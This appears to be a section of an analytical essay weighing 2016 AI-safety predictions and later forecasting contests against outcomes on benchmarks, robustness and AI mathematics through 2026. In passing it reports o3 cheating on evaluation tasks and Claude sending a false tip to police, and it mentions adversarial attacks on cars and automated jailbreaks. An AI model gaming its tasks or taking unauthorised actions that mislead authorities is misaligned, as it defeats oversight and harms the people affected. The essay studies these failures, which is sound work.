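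Many failures are never recorded. The institute estimates that human drivers do not report about half of all crashes, so both comparisons needed adjusting. Hospital failures can be harder to see. When an alarm does not go off for a patient who then develops sepsis, the case looks like any other, and the Michigan team found the missed cases only by going back through every patient's records. A chatbot's confident wrong answer usually goes unrecorded unless the user finds out and complains.

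Crash statistics also come mostly from streets where nobody is trying to fool the car. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a self-driving system stop or leave its lane by projecting false images of signs, pedestrians and lane markings. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of safe miles and still be vulnerable to this. Chatbots, by contrast, face people trying to jailbreak them every day. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeed at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, so a company that watches for repeated failures has a chance to stop them. But attacks that the company misses don't appear in its records, and a year with no recorded attacks may only mean that nobody had a reason to attack.

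## Forecasts and surveys compared with results

In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to become a bigger concern because reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments more complex, and systems more autonomous. Greater autonomy matters because a system that controls an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct, whereas a speech recogniser that only produces text for a person to read can do limited harm.

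"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Part of the reasoning was an analogy with software. A more complicated program has more bugs, and a more complicated agent has more strategies to choose from, so one of them is more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward. The paper also predicted that an agent that found such a flaw would keep exploiting it.

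None of these predictions had a date or a number attached.

### Which predictions came true

Reward hacking became a practical problem, but nobody can say whether it became more common, because there is no consistent series of measurements. METR found o3 cheating far more often on one set of tasks than on another, so a measured trend could go up or down depending on which tasks a researcher picked.

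The prediction about autonomy has a mixed record. Claude could send a false tip to a police website only because Anthropic had connected it to the internet and let it act. But Waymo's driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, while the Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe had an operator on board. Comparing autonomous systems with supervised ones can't test the prediction properly, because companies tend to give autonomy to the systems they have already made reliable. Amodei and colleagues claimed that a given flaw does more damage when nobody is checking, and these cases fit that claim.

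Some passing remarks in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have held up better than its main predictions. The paper warned that a language model might produce offensive text while rating it acceptable with high confidence, and that a safety check relying on a trained model might fail silently. It also noted that a system that must act quickly may be unable to ask a person for help, as happened with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

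### Bets on solutions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) predicted problems better than it predicted their solutions. For distribution shift, it discussed three types of approach.

The first assumes a *well-specified* model, meaning that the family of models an engineer chooses from includes one that describes the world correctly. Examples include reweighting under covariate shift and generative models of the data.

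The second assumes only a *partially specified* model, in which the engineer commits to a few facts and leaves the rest open. If a delivery takes three minutes per mile, plus a delay that averages zero at every distance, an engineer can estimate the three-minute rate from past deliveries without knowing whether the delays follow a bell curve. The rate also stays correct if next month's deliveries are mostly long ones. Economists had developed many tools of this kind, and Amodei and colleagues hoped that machine learning researchers could borrow them.

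The third approach is to train on many distributions and hope that the model copes with a new one. As evidence, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported that one of its authors had seen this work in speech recognition.

| Approach | Weakness they named in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified models | Reweighting gets very noisy under large shifts; covariate shift is untestable; real models are usually mis-specified | Reweighting stayed expensive; generative models often rated strange pictures as more likely than familiar ones |
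| Partially specified models | Little developed in machine learning; perhaps limited to simple cases | A strong theorem on estimating error without labels, which depends on an independence assumption |
| Many training distributions | Needs testing on data very unlike all the training sets | The largest gains in accuracy under shift, with CLIP; still poor on kinds of image missing from the training data |

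The third approach did best by a wide margin, although it got only one paragraph in the main discussion. The gains came from collecting far more varied data and training on it in a fairly ordinary way, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed that special training methods built to exploit several sources of data did almost no better than ordinary training. The weakness that Amodei and colleagues named also remains, since CLIP did badly on handwritten digits.

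"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made its most successful prediction about a solution in its discussion of scalable oversight. The first method it listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use the predictions wherever people had no time to judge, which it said might be "eminently feasible". A year later, two of its authors helped build a reward model that learned people's preferences, and the approach is now a standard part of making chatbots. The paper also called hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them for finishing their tasks, a particularly promising approach to oversight. That method has had no comparable success in training assistants.

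The people who forecast success with reward models then did the work themselves, which makes that success weaker evidence of foresight. A researcher who names a promising method and spends the next year on it is partly announcing a plan. This doesn't apply to the problems they described, because the team didn't cause failures such as Uber's software losing track of a pedestrian.

The problems were easier to foresee than the solutions because they followed from features of machine learning that people could already see in 2016, such as overconfidence on noisy speech. The solutions depended on facts that nobody had yet, including how well a model would do after training on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

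### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest to get scorable forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win money for accurate predictions. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best published result on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and gave a range of probabilities as well as a single figure.

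Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video, and the fourth measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
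|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which should happen for about one forecast in ten. The other two results were within the ranges but near the edges.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly by chance, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked far more accurate. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the pace, because they expected MATH scores to reach 52% only in 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected even that much progress. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the paper that introduced the benchmark had reported that accuracy rose slowly with model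 size.

The contest's design may not fully explain the errors. Its prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. The score reported in June 2022 was already above the 75th percentile of that forecast.

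### Whether safety lagged behind capability

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly, a point others repeated.

One benchmark is very little evidence. Even if the four differences had nothing to do with safety, the safety benchmark would come last one time in four. The miss was also small and within the range forecasters had thought possible.

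The four results fit a split between language and vision at least as well as one between capabilities and safety. Results on both language benchmarks exceeded their forecasts by wide margins, 10 and 38 points, while results on both vision benchmarks were within 4 points of theirs. Video recognition has no special link to safety, yet the gap between its forecast and result was much closer to the gap for robustness than to the gap for MATH. Perhaps forecasters in 2021 underestimated language models, and the robustness benchmark's link to safety had little to do with how accurate its forecast was.

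The robustness record did not rise that year. The leaderboard's record in March 2021 was 66.56%, which rounds to the same 66.6% that was used to settle the forecasting question in June 2022. Forecasters had expected a gain of nearly four points in ten months.

Progress was not much faster in later years. A copy of the leaderboard that Carlini used in a data-extraction exercise shows two 2023 defences at 70.69% and 71.07%, so the record passed the forecast for June 2022 about a year late. It reached 73.71% in 2024 and had not changed by June 2025, the date set for the contest's last question. At the pace forecasters expected for the first year, the record would have reached about 84% by then.

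Simple extrapolation gives very different forecasts depending on which period the forecaster chooses. From 2017 to October 2020, the record rose by about 7 points a year. Continuing that pace from March 2021 gives about 98% in June 2025, which is higher than people score. From October 2020 to March 2021, the record rose by only 0.7 points, and continuing that pace gives 73.6%, which is almost exactly right. This match is mostly luck, because five months is far too short a period to trust.

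Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the test's ceiling is near 90%, which accounts for some of the shortfall. Between June 2022 and June 2025, the record closed about 30% of the remaining gap to 90%, or 21% of the gap to 100%. With either ceiling, robustness improved more slowly than performance on MATH, where almost half of the gap closed between 2021 and June 2022. Some researchers also doubted the robustness measure from the start. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) appeared in the year of the contest.

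Steinhardt's reading was therefore right about this benchmark, and three more years of results have strengthened it. It doesn't extend to reliability in general, because accuracy on many kinds of shifted data improved a great deal over the same period, largely through the broad training that also improved other capabilities.

### The 2023 follow-up

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022, and a year later he compared them with other people's. This time he looked only at MATH and MMLU. The best results by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

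Steinhardt's forecasts did well. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark, but both were comfortably within his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecast, and he said then that it seemed too low.

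Because he had written down his reasons along with his numbers, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and guessed that together they might add 14 points. Most of them happened, but he had forgotten that later models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also expected better ways of combining many attempts at the same problem. Researchers did find one, worth about 10 points, but it didn't count because they had trained on data that the rules excluded. A forecast can be close to the right number even when some of its reasoning is wrong, which is another reason to keep predictions of results separate from predictions of methods.

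The follow-up also changed his view of experts. In 2022 he had suspected that machine learning researchers would do even worse than the forecasters, partly because someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. In 2023 the AI experts who had made formal predictions seemed to be beating generalist forecasters. He attributed this partly to selection and partly to effort, since people think harder about a number they have to write down than about a casual remark.

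### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those experts were among 169 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together between June and October 2022 to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and 89 were experts in the subjects. Participants had to give reasons for their predictions and try to persuade one another.

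By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last row is about an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

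| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on every row, but still not well. Some of the superforecasters may not have kept up with the news. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, at about the time the best score reached 50.3%.

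Under the same tournament rules, both groups were much too *optimistic* about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

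In both subjects the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the truth in AI but further from it in climate technology. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people generally underestimate technology, or that experts know best. The experts' better results on AI might reflect knowledge, or a tendency to be hopeful about their own field that happened to be right. The tournament can't separate these explanations, and the four AI outcomes are not really independent tests, because they all depend on the progress of language models.

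Over all 38 questions, experts working in their own subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. Continuing the trend works less well when a benchmark score jumps from 7% to 50% in a year.

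### Forecasts about reliability

The four AI outcomes in the table measure how well a system performs at its best. They do not measure reliability, such as whether the system's confidence is justified or whether someone could make it fail. The institute's summary of the resolved questions covers bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and indicators of AI progress, but has no separate heading for reliability. An AI system could have won its Olympiad medal and still been easy to jailbreak without affecting any forecaster's score.

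The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* opened in March 2019, six months after a contest that shows what such robustness would involve. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) invited people to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake. Attackers could submit any picture, including a new photograph, a computer rendering or a collage. The contest's team included Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and the adversarial examples researchers Ian Goodfellow and Nicholas Carlini.

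If there is no limit on how much a picture may change, its original label may no longer apply. Brown and Olsson therefore asked several people to label each attacking picture and threw out ambiguous ones, such as a bird riding a bicycle. To win, an attacker needed only one picture that everyone agreed showed a bicycle but the classifier confidently called a bird. This is a much harder standard for a classifier than a percentage on a leaderboard, although it was allowed to be unsure about strange pictures.

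The Metaculus forecasters' median date for success was at one point 25 August 2026, with half of the probability between July 2024 and July 2029, and later 6 October 2026. Both dates have passed, and even on the far narrower CIFAR-10 test, the best model still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong. The question stays open until the end of 2030, so the forecasters may be only a few years early, but so far they have made the same kind of mistake as Hypermind's. Fewer than 80 people had taken part, which is few for a question that had been open for years.

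Such questions are scarce for practical reasons. A forecasting site needs a number that will be published by a known date, under rules everyone accepts beforehand. CIFAR-10 made a good contest question because it has a public leaderboard with a standard attack. Asking how often jailbreaks work would be less suitable, since the answer depends on who is attacking and who decides what counts as harmful.

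### Forecasts closer to 2026

People underestimated AI progress on MATH, but the wider evidence is less consistent. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 study of 64 Metaculus questions on AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* checked predictions about 2025 from the preceding years and found that most were too high. That collection is skewed, as it acknowledges, because people who make bold public predictions about the near future usually expect rapid progress.

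A survey organised by the AI Digest asked people at the start of 2025 to predict that year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Computer security challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary desktop software | 60% | 72.6% |
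| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in real code | 88% | 81% |

Two results beat their forecasts, one matched its forecast and one fell short. The result on Cybench was 20 points above its forecast, and all the misses were smaller than the 38-point miss on MATH in 2022.

Forecasts since then appear to have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* was an unusually aggressive scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by contrast, contains forecasts from mid-January of that year that soon looked too conservative. By early March, its forecast of how long a software task AI could handle already looked too low. A few months later, its prediction that AI would not get a paper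 into a top mathematics journal also looked too conservative, though that case was harder to judge.

### Whether the old pace still predicts anything

Mathematics is now the best example of a trend breaking. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. From January 2024 through August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", between five and six a month. Some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing.

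On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Mathematicians had not expected this. Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. This came 16 months after the Olympiad gold medal to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

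djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put a number on the change. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Someone who had extrapolated from those 34 years would have expected fewer than one solution in six months, and would have been wrong by a factor of about 70. The tournament's simplest rule, which had beaten nearly everyone in it, would have failed completely here.

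It is risky to predict the next seven years of progress in detecting unfamiliar inputs from the last seven, when it improved by only a few points. In 2024, the same kind of prediction would have sounded at least as convincing for number theory. Progress over the past decade was slow because it depended on human researchers with limited time.

The same methods might well solve some of the 2016 problems. Certified defences consist of theorems, and a system that can settle old questions in analysis may find stronger certificates or ways to compute them with less computing power. An AI system can also try thousands of ways to improve calibration on a fixed dataset, with a clear score after each attempt. The impossibility results are different, because even a more intelligent system can't make up for missing labels, though it might suggest which ones to collect.

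For the rest, the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how people check the answers. A false proof contains a wrong step that somebody can point to. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it attempted, which was still a major success because readers could ignore the other 91%, and 42% of the results came with complete proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within days.

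The flaws in a defence can be hard to see. "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked strong on the standard automated test until experts designed an attack for it. An AI system that invented 4,000 defences and kept those with the best scores would probably keep many that scored well without being robust, unless another system could attack each one as well as the experts did. Such an attacking system is plausible and would be very useful to defenders, but others could use it too. AISI already has an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks, so faster research helps both sides, and in Howe and colleagues' experiments the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing power. A defence also has to survive every attack invented later, unlike a theorem, which, as djbinder observes, stays proven.

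The problems with a disputed measure also need a definition that people agree on. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could solve them properly. He could do this because mathematicians broadly agree on what a sensible version looks like. Nobody has done the same for "a harmful answer" or "what people value", and people disagree about these for reasons that more research won't necessarily remove. AI could help draft definitions and find cases where they fail, but people would still have to agree on them.
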